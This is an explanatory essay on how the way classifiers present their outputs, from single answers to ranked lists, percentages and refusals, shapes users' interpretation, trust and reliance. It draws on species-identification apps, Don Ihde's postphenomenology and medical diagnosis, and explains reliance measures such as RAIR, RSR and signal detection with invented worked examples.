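# How the presentation of machine outputs affects users' interpretation and trust

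## What a classifier computes and what its user sees

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and calculates how well each label on a fixed list fits it. The labels may be plant species or kinds of skin lesion. A related type of system compares faces and ranks the people in a database by likeness. The result is a row of numbers, often thousands long, that hardly any users see. Designers decide how much of it the interface shows, which may be one name, several names in order, a percentage, some pictures for comparison, or a message that there is no answer. Those decisions can change what people conclude and how readily they act on it. Researchers have studied this effect mostly in medicine, forensic identification and experiments where people label images. Apps that name wild plants, animals and fungi are an easier starting point because anyone with a phone can try one and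 their makers publicly describe how the displays work.

### From photograph to scores

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs that pass those numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. According to Alex Shepard, a developer at the nature-recording platform iNaturalist, early layers pick out colours and lines, and later ones pick out patterns of lines and the beginnings of an outline (reported in Simons, 2017, *Identify Anything, Anywhere, Instantly (Well, Almost) With the Newest iNaturalist Release*). The last layer produces one raw number for each label. Engineers train the network on photos that people have identified, and an automatic procedure adjusts the arithmetic until the right label tends to get the highest number.

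Raw numbers of this kind have no natural scale. The usual remedy is a formula known as softmax, which turns them into scores between 0 and 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

Here *z*ᵢ is the raw number for label *i*, *n* is the number of labels, and *p*ᵢ is the score. Suppose, in an invented example, that a walker photographs a mushroom and that the app has only five labels, A to E. Species A is edible and species B is poisonous. The last layer gives 2.27, 1.69, 0.88, 0.47 and 0.00. Exponentiation makes these 9.68, 5.42, 2.41, 1.60 and 1.00, which add up to 20.11, and division by that total gives the scores:

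| Label | A (edible) | B (poisonous) | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The scores sum to one whatever the photo contains, so if the mushroom belongs to a sixth species that the engineers never included, the formula still divides the whole total among A to E. iNaturalist's *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly?* warns users that their species may not be among the possible suggestions. It also says that the model has learned from typical iNaturalist photos of a species, so it may fail to identify a pinned insect. In *AI Suggestions in Fungal Observations*, a 2025 thread on the platform's user forum, a contributor describes a white *Amanita* found in North America. The top suggestion was *Amanita bisporigera*, but several close relatives were also possible, and one of them has no formal description yet and so cannot appear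 in the list.

### One result, five displays

Outside developers who use Pl@ntNet, a French-led plant-identification project, choose how much of its output their users see. Pl@ntNet's documentation page *Single-species identification* gives a sample result in which the top species has a score of 0.90734 and the runner-up, from the same genus, 0.05933. A developer can show the whole list from highest score to lowest, limit its length, or use only the "bestMatch" field, which holds the top name and no score. The developer can also show the Latin name or one of three English names, and can round the score or leave it out. The service normally rejects pictures of landscapes, people and objects, but a developer can turn this off, and the service then returns plant names even for a photo of something other than a plant.

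The same freedom applies to the mushroom. Suppose that A, B and C belong to one genus, the rank above species.

| Display | What the walker reads |
|---|---|
| Single answer (top-1) | Species A |
| Ranked candidates (top-k, here with k = 3) | 1. Species A; 2. Species B; 3. Species C |
| List with percentages | A 48%, B 27%, C 12%, D 8%, E 5% |
| Broader group | Probably this genus |
| Refusal | No confident identification |

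The single answer leaves out the most information. It omits a 27% score for a poisonous species, and the walker would read the same words if A had scored 99%.

A ranked list shows the user B, which may be enough to stop them from eating the mushroom, but it doesn't show how far apart the candidates are. As one user put it in *Computer Vision should tell us how sure it is of its suggestions*, another iNaturalist forum thread, the first choice in a list of bad choices is not the same as the first in a list of good ones. A list of fixed length also leaves out the lower-ranked candidates, here D and E. Some systems instead vary the length from case to case, as prediction sets do.

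Percentages restore the gaps between candidates, but they depend on which candidates the designers included. An interface that drops D and E and rescales the other three to 100 would print 55% for A. If a filter removed B because nobody expects it in the area, rescaling would raise A to 66% and the user would not see the poisonous candidate. A percentage also doesn't show how harmful a mistake would be, and 27%, though a modest score, is an intolerable chance of eating something poisonous.

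The broader group is a much safer answer, since the scores of A, B and C add up to 0.87. But it hides which species leads, and because the genus has an edible and a poisonous member, it doesn't tell the walker whether the mushroom is edible. That may be the right outcome. Whether the app refuses to name a species depends on a threshold. If the designers require a score of 0.50, A falls just short and the app names no species, but if they require 0.45, it names A. A bare refusal also hides the useful fact that two species share three-quarters of the total, and it looks the same as the refusal for a photo of a shoe.

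### What species-identification apps show now

All five displays, or close variants, are in use. Pl@ntNet's own app gives a scientific name, a common name and a confidence level with its suggestions, according to INRAE (2026), the French agricultural research institute. The German app Flora Incognita shows either a single species or a short list in order of probability, with a fact sheet for each species that includes its toxicity. *The Flora Incognita app* (Mäder, Boho and colleagues, 2021) describes how the app asks for more photos, for instance of a leaf or a flower, until one species has a high enough score or extra photos stop adding information.

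iRecord, a British recording system, shows the three highest-scoring species and replaces the figures with colours: red for 0–39%, amber for 40–69% and green for 70–100%. Skinner and Hutchinson, in *Image recognition in iRecord*, explain that users could easily misread the raw figure as the chance that the identification is correct, when it depends heavily on the model and on very uneven training photos. Their evaluation on more than 6.2 million images put the right species first for 83% of them and among the top three for 89%. So a third of the way down the page of candidates there is a real, if modest, gain: about six photos in every hundred where a single answer would have been wrong and a short list contains the truth. The colours have a cost of their own. In the mushroom example A would be amber, while B at 27% and E at 5% would both be red, and red beside a poisonous species would mean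 only that its score was low.

iNaturalist has changed its display several times. In 2017 the app named a genus it was "pretty sure" of and listed ten species beneath; if no genus scored well enough it moved up to a family or an order, and failing that it showed a refusal, followed by a few similar-looking species anyway. The current iPhone app, which reached version 1.0 in 2025, can open on a match screen built around one top suggestion. iNaturalist's *New setting available for simplified observation flow* gives the reason: a suggestion with a high enough score should leave fewer errors for the community to correct. The makers' release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of iNaturalistReactNative*, add a separate screen for photos with no top suggestion and only low-confidence ones. The iPhone app prints percentages. The older Android app does not, as bocelen, in *Feature parity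 request*, complained in 2026, and a replacement was in closed testing by July of that year, according to iNaturalist (2026).

The platform changes the list in two ways before users see it. By default, it shows only similar-looking species that a separate location model predicts for the area, if there are any, as iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* explains. It also adds up scores along the tree of life to find a broader group with a higher total, as a staff member describes in the comments to iNaturalist's *New computer vision model*. In one result that a user posted in *Iphone app AI percentages*, the wildflower *Trillium erectum* had 29.9% and its genus 84.2%. A reader who saw only the genus score would think the identification much more certain than a reader who saw only the species score.

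### When a photo cannot settle the species

The main complaint against these apps is that they obscure the limits of photographs. Many invertebrates must be dissected before anyone can name the species, and many mosses and lichens must be examined under a microscope. Hearne, in *iNaturalist's flaws leave people with a false impression of the world*, doesn't blame the apps for this limit but argues that the way they present results hides it. A field guide describes the features that separate similar species, and an identification key takes the reader through them one choice at a time, so a reader who cannot see a feature knows where the attempt failed and gives up. An app offers little more than names with varying degrees of certainty, and users can easily accept one without much thought. Hearne has had an app identify hemlock water dropwort, which is poisonous, as parsley.

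The fungus specialist who opened the 2025 forum thread goes further and estimates that more than 90% of iNaturalist's fungal records are wrong, mostly because of automated suggestions. That looks far too high. Another contributor pointed to the platform's own accuracy experiments, in which reviewers judged 72% of sampled fungal records correct. But the other 28% were wrong or in doubt, and the sample included records that people had already had a chance to correct.

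The scores are part of the difficulty because the same score can have different causes, and the display looks the same for each. A score of 0.48 for A may mean that the photo is blurred, in which case a second photo would help. It may mean that the photo doesn't show the underside of the cap, which the walker could supply by turning the mushroom over. Or it may mean that A and B look alike in every photo and only a microscope will separate them.

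Designers have partial remedies. Flora Incognita deals with the first two situations by requesting more pictures. According to Botany One's *How far can better technique take a plant app*, iNaturalist bases each suggestion on one photo even when the user has uploaded several. For the third situation, Mäder and colleagues did not divide six difficult plant genera, including dandelions and brambles, into species in Flora Incognita's list of labels, so no dandelion photo could produce a species name. iNaturalist does something similar case by case when it moves up to a broader group, and one identifier in the fungus thread found that the new app does this more often, and usually sensibly.

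### Calibration

In the discussion under the Android request, a user asked what the percentages mean, and whether nine out of ten suggestions with a 90% score should be right. They should be if the scores are calibrated, which means that the stated confidence matches how often the suggestions are right. If an app shows 90% for each of 100 photos and about 90 of the names are correct, the app is calibrated at that level. If 70 are correct, it is overconfident, and if 98 are, it is underconfident.

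Softmax does not guarantee that its percentages match the real frequencies. In the mushroom example, dividing every raw number by two before applying the formula would give A 34% and B 25% instead of 48% and 27%. The order would stay the same, so a ranked list without figures would not change. But at most one of the two sets of percentages can match the real frequencies, and checking whether either does requires a comparison with known answers.

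Such comparisons need many cases. The user who posted the *Trillium* result also listed eleven top scores, which average 92%, and reported that one of the eleven names was wrong, a success rate of 91%. The close match proves little, since one more error would have lowered the success rate to 82%.

Calibration also differs from accuracy. An app that is right for 83% of photos and prints "83%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated overall, but users can't use that figure to tell a good answer from a bad one. A figure that is right on average can also be far off for a particular group. Skinner and Hutchinson found that the first suggestion was correct for 92% of moth images and 14% of moss images, so an average figure could badly mislead someone who photographs only mosses.

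### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, and researchers can measure it by counting how often users follow or reject the output. A user's trust and reliance often differ. Someone may accept a plant name from an app without trusting the app much, while a botanist who thinks highly of it may still check every result against an identification key.

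The terms for mistakes people make in relying on machine outputs come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and largely from research on aircraft cockpits and other automated control systems. Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described these in 1997 as "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in their work on automated decision aids. It is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own examination of the evidence.

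If the mushroom is really B and the walker eats it because the screen showed A, that is over-reliance. If it is A and the walker throws it away although the screen showed A, that is under-reliance, and the walker loses a meal. Automation bias occurs before either decision, when the walker sees a name on the screen and doesn't turn the mushroom over to look at the gills, even if the name is correct.

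## The hermeneutic account of reading a machine's result

When the walker reads "Species A" on the screen and doesn't turn the mushroom over, the walker is looking at a name instead of the mushroom. The American philosopher Don Ihde described this kind of substitution in his 1990 book *Technology and the Lifeworld*, using thermometers and control panels as examples (the relevant chapter also appears in Turkish in Ihde's *Tekniklerin Fenomenolojisi*, 2020). His work gave rise to postphenomenology, a school that studies how particular devices change people's experience of the world. Phenomenology is the philosophical description of experience from the standpoint of the person who has it. The "post" marks a break with the search for timeless essences. Rosenberger (2024) traces that break to American pragmatism and postmodern thought in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*.

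### Four relations between people and devices

In what Ihde calls an embodiment relation, the device becomes part of the person who perceives. Someone who wears glasses looks through them at the street and soon hardly notices them. A blind person feels the pavement through a cane, and a practised driver feels how far the car is from the kerb. Ihde writes this as (I–technology) → world, where the brackets join the person and the device into one unit and the arrow points to what the person attends to.

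In a hermeneutic relation, a person learns about the world by reading a device. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and it began with texts. Ihde writes the relation as I → (technology–world), because the reader sees only the page or dial and relies on its connection to the world.

In an alterity relation, a person treats the device almost as another being, as people do with a robot. In a background relation, the device works unnoticed, like central heating. FutureLearn, an online course provider, summarizes the four relations as embodying a technology, reading it, interacting with it or leaving it in the background. A single plant app can involve all four. The examples in this table are not Ihde's.

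| Relation | Scheme | In a plant app |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I–technology) → world | The user looks at the mushroom through the phone's camera |
| Hermeneutic | I → (technology–world) | The user reads a species name |
| Alterity | I → technology (–world) | The user asks a chatbot about the photo and thanks it for the answer |
| Background | I (technology/world) | A location filter removes species and the user doesn't notice |

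### The thermometer and the control panel

Ihde imagines sitting by a fire on a winter day while snow blows past the window. The person indoors can see that it is cold but can't feel it. A thermometer outside reads −2°, so the person knows how cold it is but still can't feel it. An embodied version would need something like heat-conducting material in the wall, so that a hand could feel the cold from inside. The thermometer shows a number that doesn't resemble cold and means cold only to someone who has learned to read it.

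People who read a thermometer usually know at once how warm or cold it is outside. But in countries that use Celsius, Ihde has to convert the number deliberately before it means much to him. He concludes that whether a relation is hermeneutic depends on where perception stops, not on how quickly the reader understands the number, and in both cases perception stops at the thermometer.

The person by the fire can check the reading by going outside, so Ihde changes the example to a sealed, windowless house where instruments are the only access to the weather. He thinks the operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, were in that position. They knew the reactor only through their control panel, and Ihde attributes part of the dangerous delay to misread instruments. He also faults the layout, because the dials and indicators did not form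 a pattern that people could take in easily. In a four-engined aircraft, by contrast, designers arrange the engine-speed gauges so that the pilot can see at a glance which engine's speed differs from the others. From the start, then, the account holds that the same readings can be easy or hard to use depending on their arrangement.

A better layout does not help when the connection between the instrument and the world has failed. Ihde calls the place where this can happen the "enigma position". With a telescope, it lies between the person and the lens, and a flaw there tends to show up as blur or false colour. With a control panel, it lies between the technology and the world, where the operator cannot see it. A broken gauge still shows a figure, which looks the same as a true one. To find the fault, the operator has to compare the reading with what the gauge measures or with a separate source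 of information.

The best-known failure at Three Mile Island was of this type. A valve stuck open, but a light on the panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Ihde gives an example from docking his boat. He moved the gear lever out of forward and then into reverse, but the boat kept going forward because the linkage had rusted. He could tell that the lever's position was wrong mostly from the boat's movement, together with an odd feel in the lever. A walker who wants to catch an app's mistake likewise needs evidence besides the app's result, such as the gills, a spore print or the opinion of a person who knows mushrooms.

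A species name is also further from its object than many instrument readings are. Ihde describes a series of images that look less and less like what they represent. Tinted glasses change a scene slightly, and an infrared satellite photograph keeps the shape of a coastline but gives its vegetation unfamiliar colours. A star's spectrum is a row of coloured lines that doesn't resemble a star, but an astronomer can read the star's chemical composition from it. If a machine then turns the spectrum into numbers, the object is even harder to recognise. Engineers can reverse this last step, for example by rebuilding a picture of Venus from the numbers a space probe sends. A classifier's interface does something similar when it turns scores back into a name or a few sample photos. The result is easy to read again, whether or not the steps in between went well.

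The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek treats embodiment and reading as two ends of a continuum. In a passage quoted in Romele's *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology* (2024), he adds that reality has less room to express itself towards the reading end. For example, a photo of the mushroom still contains details that nobody asked about, such as a ring on the stem, but the words "Species A" leave them out.

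### Practice, habit and more than one reading

Reading a new script or scale takes effort at first, but the effort disappears once a person has learned it. Ihde writes that for a skilled reader, what an instrument shows becomes as direct as visually inspecting a specimen. This fluency makes instruments usable, but it doesn't help with a broken gauge, which a skilled operator reads as quickly as a working one.

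Skill also directs attention. *Co-designing diagnosis* (Kudina and de Boer, 2021) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists missed it, although most of those had looked straight at it. The experiment involved no classifier, but it shows that experts can miss what they are not looking for.

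Ihde's followers describe such habits using a second idea, multistability, which means that one device supports several stable uses and readings, though not unlimited ones. Rosenberger's example is a pen, which people can use to write or as a weapon, but not for just any purpose. He calls the bodily and interpretive approach that a person brings to a device a "relational strategy", and the use that prevails in a community the "dominant stability". After a lifetime of writing, a person immediately sees a new pen as something to write with. What people notice varies in the same way. Most passers-by pay no attention to security cameras, while someone with a particular job or interest may look for them.

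Designers can also prevent a use. Rosenberger's main case is the public bench with added armrests, which people can sit on but can't sleep on. iRecord's switch from percentages to colours was a milder step of this kind, since it made the score harder to misread in one way.

Verbeek's theory of technological mediation holds that a device helps to shape what the world is for a person, what that person can do and what they have to decide. In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, Kudina (2023) cites his argument, from a study of ultrasound in pregnancy, that the way a fetus appears on the screen affects what parents deliberate about and feel responsible for. A confidence score could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A doctor who sees "malignant, 48%" on a screen has to decide whether 48% is enough to act on, a question that didn't exist in quite that form before the figure appeared.

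### Machine learning in medical diagnosis

Diagnosis was a kind of reading before machine learning. Kudina and de Boer start from the philosopher and physician Drew Leder, who described several "texts" that a doctor has to bring together, including the patient's bodily signals, the story that patient and doctor build, the findings of the physical examination, and the graphs and numbers from instruments. They also draw on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation, who argued that nobody can begin to interpret without some prior judgement. They call these judgements biases, without meaning the word negatively, and argue that a doctor needs them to get started and should test them against other views.

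A classifier adds to the instrumental text, but Kudina and de Boer also call it a co-interpreter. It suggests its own diagnosis, based on training data that have their own slant. They note that ranked and sometimes colour-coded results can change a doctor's mind about an initial diagnosis, and that experienced specialists in one skin-cancer study treated the suggestions as something like a second opinion. The same research includes a case in which a classifier widened human attention. It had drawn on the sun-damaged skin around one type of lesion, while doctors tended to look only at the lesion. Medical students who learned to look at the surrounding skin raised their accuracy for that type from 32.5% to 47.3%.

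They advise bringing in other people. In several South Korean hospitals, teams of at least five senior and junior doctors compared a system's options, shown on a large wall screen, with their own. Junior doctors could then question both the machine and their seniors. The example shows that the practice is feasible, but it does not measure how much the shared screen improved decisions.

A year later, de Boer and Kudina (2022) were more worried. In *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, they observe that diagnostic algorithms tend to present a diagnosis as a categorical interpretation, which may neglect the patient's particular circumstances. Doctors may find it harder to disagree and may come to distrust their own judgement. One of the paper's cases is IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose developers trained it at a single New York hospital with mostly affluent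 patients. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that it favoured American prescribing habits, although their own patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects. They could correct for this because they knew local practice independently of the display. De Boer and Kudina base their concern about disagreement on an earlier article by other researchers, and they did not measure how often doctors defer to the system.

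They also ask what becomes of a doctor's duty to give reasons when a system is opaque. They expect doctors to learn more and developers to explain more when the system is opaque only to certain people, since a developer could then explain to a doctor how the model works. When a system is opaque to everyone, including its developers, a doctor can't reconstruct every step behind the diagnosis, and it is unclear who should answer for it.

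In *Rethinking explainability*, Friedrich, Mason and Malone (2022) draw a calmer conclusion from the same philosophy. They argue that the dispute over black-box systems, whose inner workings people can't follow, has made explainability look like a bigger problem than it is. In their view, explainability is one feature of mediation among others and matters more to physicians than to patients. They also hold that its absence brings nothing new to the encounter between physician and patient. The point about patients is plausible, since most already accept diagnoses whose reasoning they couldn't reconstruct.

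The matter is less clear for physicians. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, whom Kudina and de Boer discuss, point out that a colleague can give reasons for a judgement, which helps a doctor decide how much weight it deserves, while many classifiers cannot. Kudina and de Boer rightly reply that human expertise is also partly opaque, even to the expert, but a colleague can usually still answer a follow-up question about the case. A hospital can record the past mistakes of both colleagues and classifiers, and such a record may help a doctor more than an account of the classifier's arithmetic would.

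### Do classifiers interpret?

In Ihde's examples only people interpret. The philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argued in 2020 that face-recognition systems also interpret, and called this "machine hermeneutics". *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations* (Hongladarom and van der Vaeren, 2024) restates the idea that the system interprets a face before it presents a result. A police officer who reads "probable match" has to interpret the system's interpretation, whereas one who compares two photographs interprets the faces directly.

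Ihde's scheme needs an extra term to show this, perhaps I → (display–classifier–world). This longer version is not in the sources, but it separates two hidden connections. The system may rank the wrong person first (the connection between world and classifier), and the designers may leave out a runner-up with nearly the same score (the connection between classifier and display). The officer can't detect either problem from a screen that shows one name.

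Hongladarom and van der Vaeren argue that ChatGPT interprets. They are answering the objection that such systems only multiply and add numbers, and that a formula such as softmax involves no grasp of what a face or a mushroom is. They accept that a thermometer doesn't interpret, since its liquid merely expands and the user does the reading. But they argue that ChatGPT relates a prompt to a large network of learned connections and adapts its output accordingly. They also address its lack of senses and feelings, replying that people too learn about much of the world from texts, and that animals make sense of their surroundings in ways that humans don't share. When they asked ChatGPT whether it understood language as humans do, it said no, but they give this little weight because people had shaped how it describes itself.

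These replies weaken the objection but do not show that the machine interprets. A machine could perform well by calculation alone, and the two philosophers call their own approach speculative. They also mention that models learn to connect a picture of a dog with the word "dog" from images that people have labelled, so one could instead say that those people did the interpreting and the system extends their work to new cases.

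A user has reason to treat a classifier's output as a proposed reading of the photo, whether or not "interpretation" is the right word for what happens inside the machine. An accurate thermometer gives the same number whenever the temperature is the same, but a classifier may give different names for two photos of the same mushroom, and a system trained on other photos may give yet another. Each answer is one of several that a reasonable design could have produced, and it depends on choices about labels and training data that the user can't see.

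Hongladarom and van der Vaeren extend the account to language models with the schema I → ChatGPT → (data-)world. Someone who asks for good places to visit in summer learns about those places through a system that, in the form they discuss, has access to them only as data. A chatbot's reply is in ordinary prose and, unlike a spectrum, can be read without special training, which helps to explain why people without technical knowledge took to chatbots so quickly. The ordinary prose may also make it harder for users to notice that they are interpreting a machine's output.

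Chatbots fit the alterity relation as well. Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, thinks AI challenges this category, and reports work by Selin Gerlek and Sebastian Weydner-Volkmann on how people carry greetings and politeness into their exchanges with ChatGPT. If a language model explains a classifier's result, the user therefore reads a further interpretation, in a form that people are used to hearing from one another.

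### Criticisms of the school

Critics often complain that postphenomenology describes technologies without judging them. The philosopher Albert Borgmann thought that Ihde's later work took an essentially affirmative view of technology. Ihde did hesitate to criticise, partly because multistability makes it hard to predict what people will do with a device. Rosenberger disagrees with this hesitation, arguing that the school's practical outlook obliges its members to take up political and ethical questions, as he does with benches that keep homeless people from sleeping on them. But he grants that the framework contains no theory of rights or democracy and has to borrow one. His reply defends the school's members but largely concedes the complaint about the framework. Researchers can use the scheme I → (technology–world) to identify where a display hides a doubtful result, but they need other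 grounds to decide whether hiding it was wrong.

Romele makes a more serious criticism, arguing that Ihde's project has failed. Ihde planned two programmes, one on relations between people, devices and the world, and another on how cultures give devices their meaning. Romele argues that Ihde's followers pursued the first almost exclusively and so set aside the social, symbolic and economic conditions that determine what a device is. He says, for instance, that nobody can understand the present state of AI apart from an economic system that favours consumption and waste. *Missing Ihde*, an article on the lack of a phenomenology of technology, likewise objects that Ihde overlooks the background that shapes both the mediations and how people interpret them.

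Ihde's own book offers a partial defence, since it holds that bodily perception always takes place within a cultural setting. But Kudina concedes that the school has stressed technologies and now needs to pay more attention to particular people and their surroundings. Rosenberger adds that the school never claimed to explain everything and that many of its members combine its approach with social theories. The criticism is largely right for the study of displays. Whether a junior doctor overrules a screen may depend on workload, on who is liable for a mistake and on what the senior doctor thinks, and the scheme accounts for none of these. The South Korean example is useful because it describes the room in which the screen is used as well as the screen itself.

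Luca Possati, whose work Mykhailov summarises, adds that the school has written too little about breakdowns. This is surprising, given how much Ihde emphasised his rusty gear linkage. The gap matters here because over-reliance becomes a problem when the system is wrong.

### What to expect of single answers and ranked lists

None of these philosophers tested displays against one another, and their account can't predict the size of an effect. The expectations below are inferences from their account, except where a source is named.

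On this account, users shown a single answer should come to read the name as if they were seeing the thing itself, because the screen gives them nothing to compare it with and, with practice, they stop noticing that they are interpreting. Over-reliance should be worst where users have no separate way to check, as with the sealed house, and users should check less often after a run of correct answers. Knowledge of the mushrooms or lesions themselves should help much more than skill with the app alone, which only makes the reading faster.

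A ranked list at least shows that the photo allows more than one reading. It should encourage comparison, and it gives the user specific alternatives to check against the object. But the list is also multistable. One user may treat it as a set of possibilities to investigate, and another may take the first entry as a verdict and discount the rest. Numbering, a larger first entry or a green label would all favour the second reading. Kudina and de Boer's account of ranked and coloured results in diagnosis supports part of this.

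A list also has the same enigma position as a single answer. All its entries come from one photo and one classifier, so similar-looking candidates are not independent pieces of evidence. If the true species is missing from the labels, a list of ten wrong names may look more thorough than one wrong name but be no closer to the truth. The account therefore suggests that lists will help most when users go back to the mushroom with the alternatives in mind. It also suggests that lists will help little, or even add false assurance, when users compare the entries only with one another.

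## How trust and reliance are measured

To find out whether a ranked list makes people compare candidates or only reassures them, an experimenter has to know what they thought before they saw it. In most studies, therefore, a participant looks at a case and gives an answer, sees the machine's output, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which 20 asked for a first answer. Four, including some that used both methods, showed the output from the start. Showing the output first is closer to how people use a plant app, but it leaves no record of what they would have answered on their own.

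### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the machine's ÷ all final answers

It can be high even if participants ignore the machine, because a good botanist and a good app will mostly give the same names. The switch fraction leaves those cases out:

switch fraction = changes to the machine's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the machine's

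When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a mole is malignant at 30%, sees a machine's estimate of 70%, and revises the figure to 40%. The weight of advice is the doctor's 10-point shift divided by the 40-point gap between the two initial estimates, or 0.25. It would be 0 if the doctor had kept the first estimate and 1 if the doctor had adopted the machine's.

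None of these measures shows whether following the machine was a good idea. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two that do, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Both use only cases where exactly one party starts out right:

RAIR = switches to the machine's right answer ÷ cases where only the machine was right at first

RSR = right first answers that the person keeps ÷ cases where only the person was right at first

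Someone who always follows the machine has a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 1 and a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A person who reliably picks the better answer scores 1 on both.

Many studies instead report over-reliance and under-reliance, and they don't all count the same cases. If a participant starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong, the traditional method counts that as over-reliance. RAIR and RSR exclude the case because neither the participant's first answer nor the advice was right.

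### Two displays with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical example, two groups of people identify 100 photos with a machine's help. Both see the same machine answers, but in different displays.

| At first | Cases | Right at the end, display one | Right at the end, display two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the machine right | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 4 | 7 |
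| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 78 |

Display one has a RAIR of 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70, and an RSR of 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40, compared with 0.55 and 0.70 for display two. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the choice of display made no difference. But people using display one give up six right answers for wrong ones, compared with three for display two, though they miss fewer chances to correct themselves, six rather than nine. If the ten cases where only the person is right are poisonous mushrooms that the machine labels as edible, display two is clearly the safer design.

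Both displays improve on the 70 that people would get right alone, but neither improves on the 80 that the machine would get alone. Someone who chose the right answer whenever either they or the machine had it would get 90. A ranked list could push the score above 90, since it might include the correct species when neither the person nor the machine had put it first. RAIR and RSR would not measure that benefit.

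Real experiments produce similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory offers another way to describe the two displays. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as deciding whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. It separates how well people can tell a signal from noise (their sensitivity) from how readily they report one (their criterion). For reliance, the "signal" is good advice and the "report" is a switch to the machine's answer. Let *H* be the share of good advice that people adopt, which is RAIR, and *F* the share of bad advice that they adopt, which is 1 − RSR. Then:

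sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with *z*(0.5) = 0. A *d*′ of zero means people adopt good and bad advice equally often. A negative *c* means they lean towards switching, and a positive *c* means they lean against it.

| | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity *d*′ | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
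| Display one | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Display two | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

People who use display two are more than twice as sensitive as those who use display one, but they lose the advantage because they are too reluctant to switch to the machine's answer. The machine is right in 20 of the 30 disputed cases, so they should lean towards it. Under the theory's usual assumptions, their best criterion would be about −1.07, which would give them just under 81 right answers, slightly more than the machine gets alone. With the low sensitivity of display one, the best policy is to follow the machine almost every time and get 80. Designers could therefore improve display two by telling people how often the machine is right when they disagree with it. The same advice would help users of display one only by leading them to accept nearly all of the machine's answers.

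A higher score for appropriate reliance can thus come from a change in criterion alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, and chance could easily explain this difference. The pattern looks more like a slightly greater willingness to follow advice than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

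### Following at the wrong rate, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the usual definitions of reliance. When people with a machine do better than people alone but worse than the machine alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet when researchers examine individual mistakes, they often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance. Display one fits this pattern. Its users would do better by following the machine more often, but they already accept six of its ten wrong suggestions.

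Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the machine's answer when it differs from their own. It says nothing about right and wrong. They then compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees both answers and the case itself, using four scores:

| Score | Meaning | Display one | Display two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, *R*₀ | The better of always following the machine and always following the person | 80 | 80 |
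| Benchmark, *R* | The best choice in each case, given the available information | 90 | 90 |
| Constrained benchmark, *R*ᵐ | The best possible score at the reliance level people actually had | 90 | 84 |
| Behaviour, *B* | What people scored | 78 | 78 |

The figures come from applying the framework to the invented example, assuming that both parties give the same wrong answer in the ten cases where neither is right and that a perfect judge could always tell who is right. Users of display one followed the machine in 20 of 30 disagreements. A perfect judge would also follow it 20 times, so *R*ᵐ is 90. Users of display two followed it only 14 times. A perfect judge limited to following it 14 times would adopt 14 of the 20 good suggestions and keep all ten of the person's right answers, so *R*ᵐ is 84.

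The distance between *R* and *R*₀, here 10, is the most that combining the two parties could add. Guo and colleagues use it as a unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

For display one, the reliance loss is 0 and the discrimination loss is 1.2, so people follow the machine as often as a perfect judge would, but in the wrong cases. For display two, each loss is 0.6. The total is 1.2 for both displays, which exceeds 1 because people performed below the baseline.

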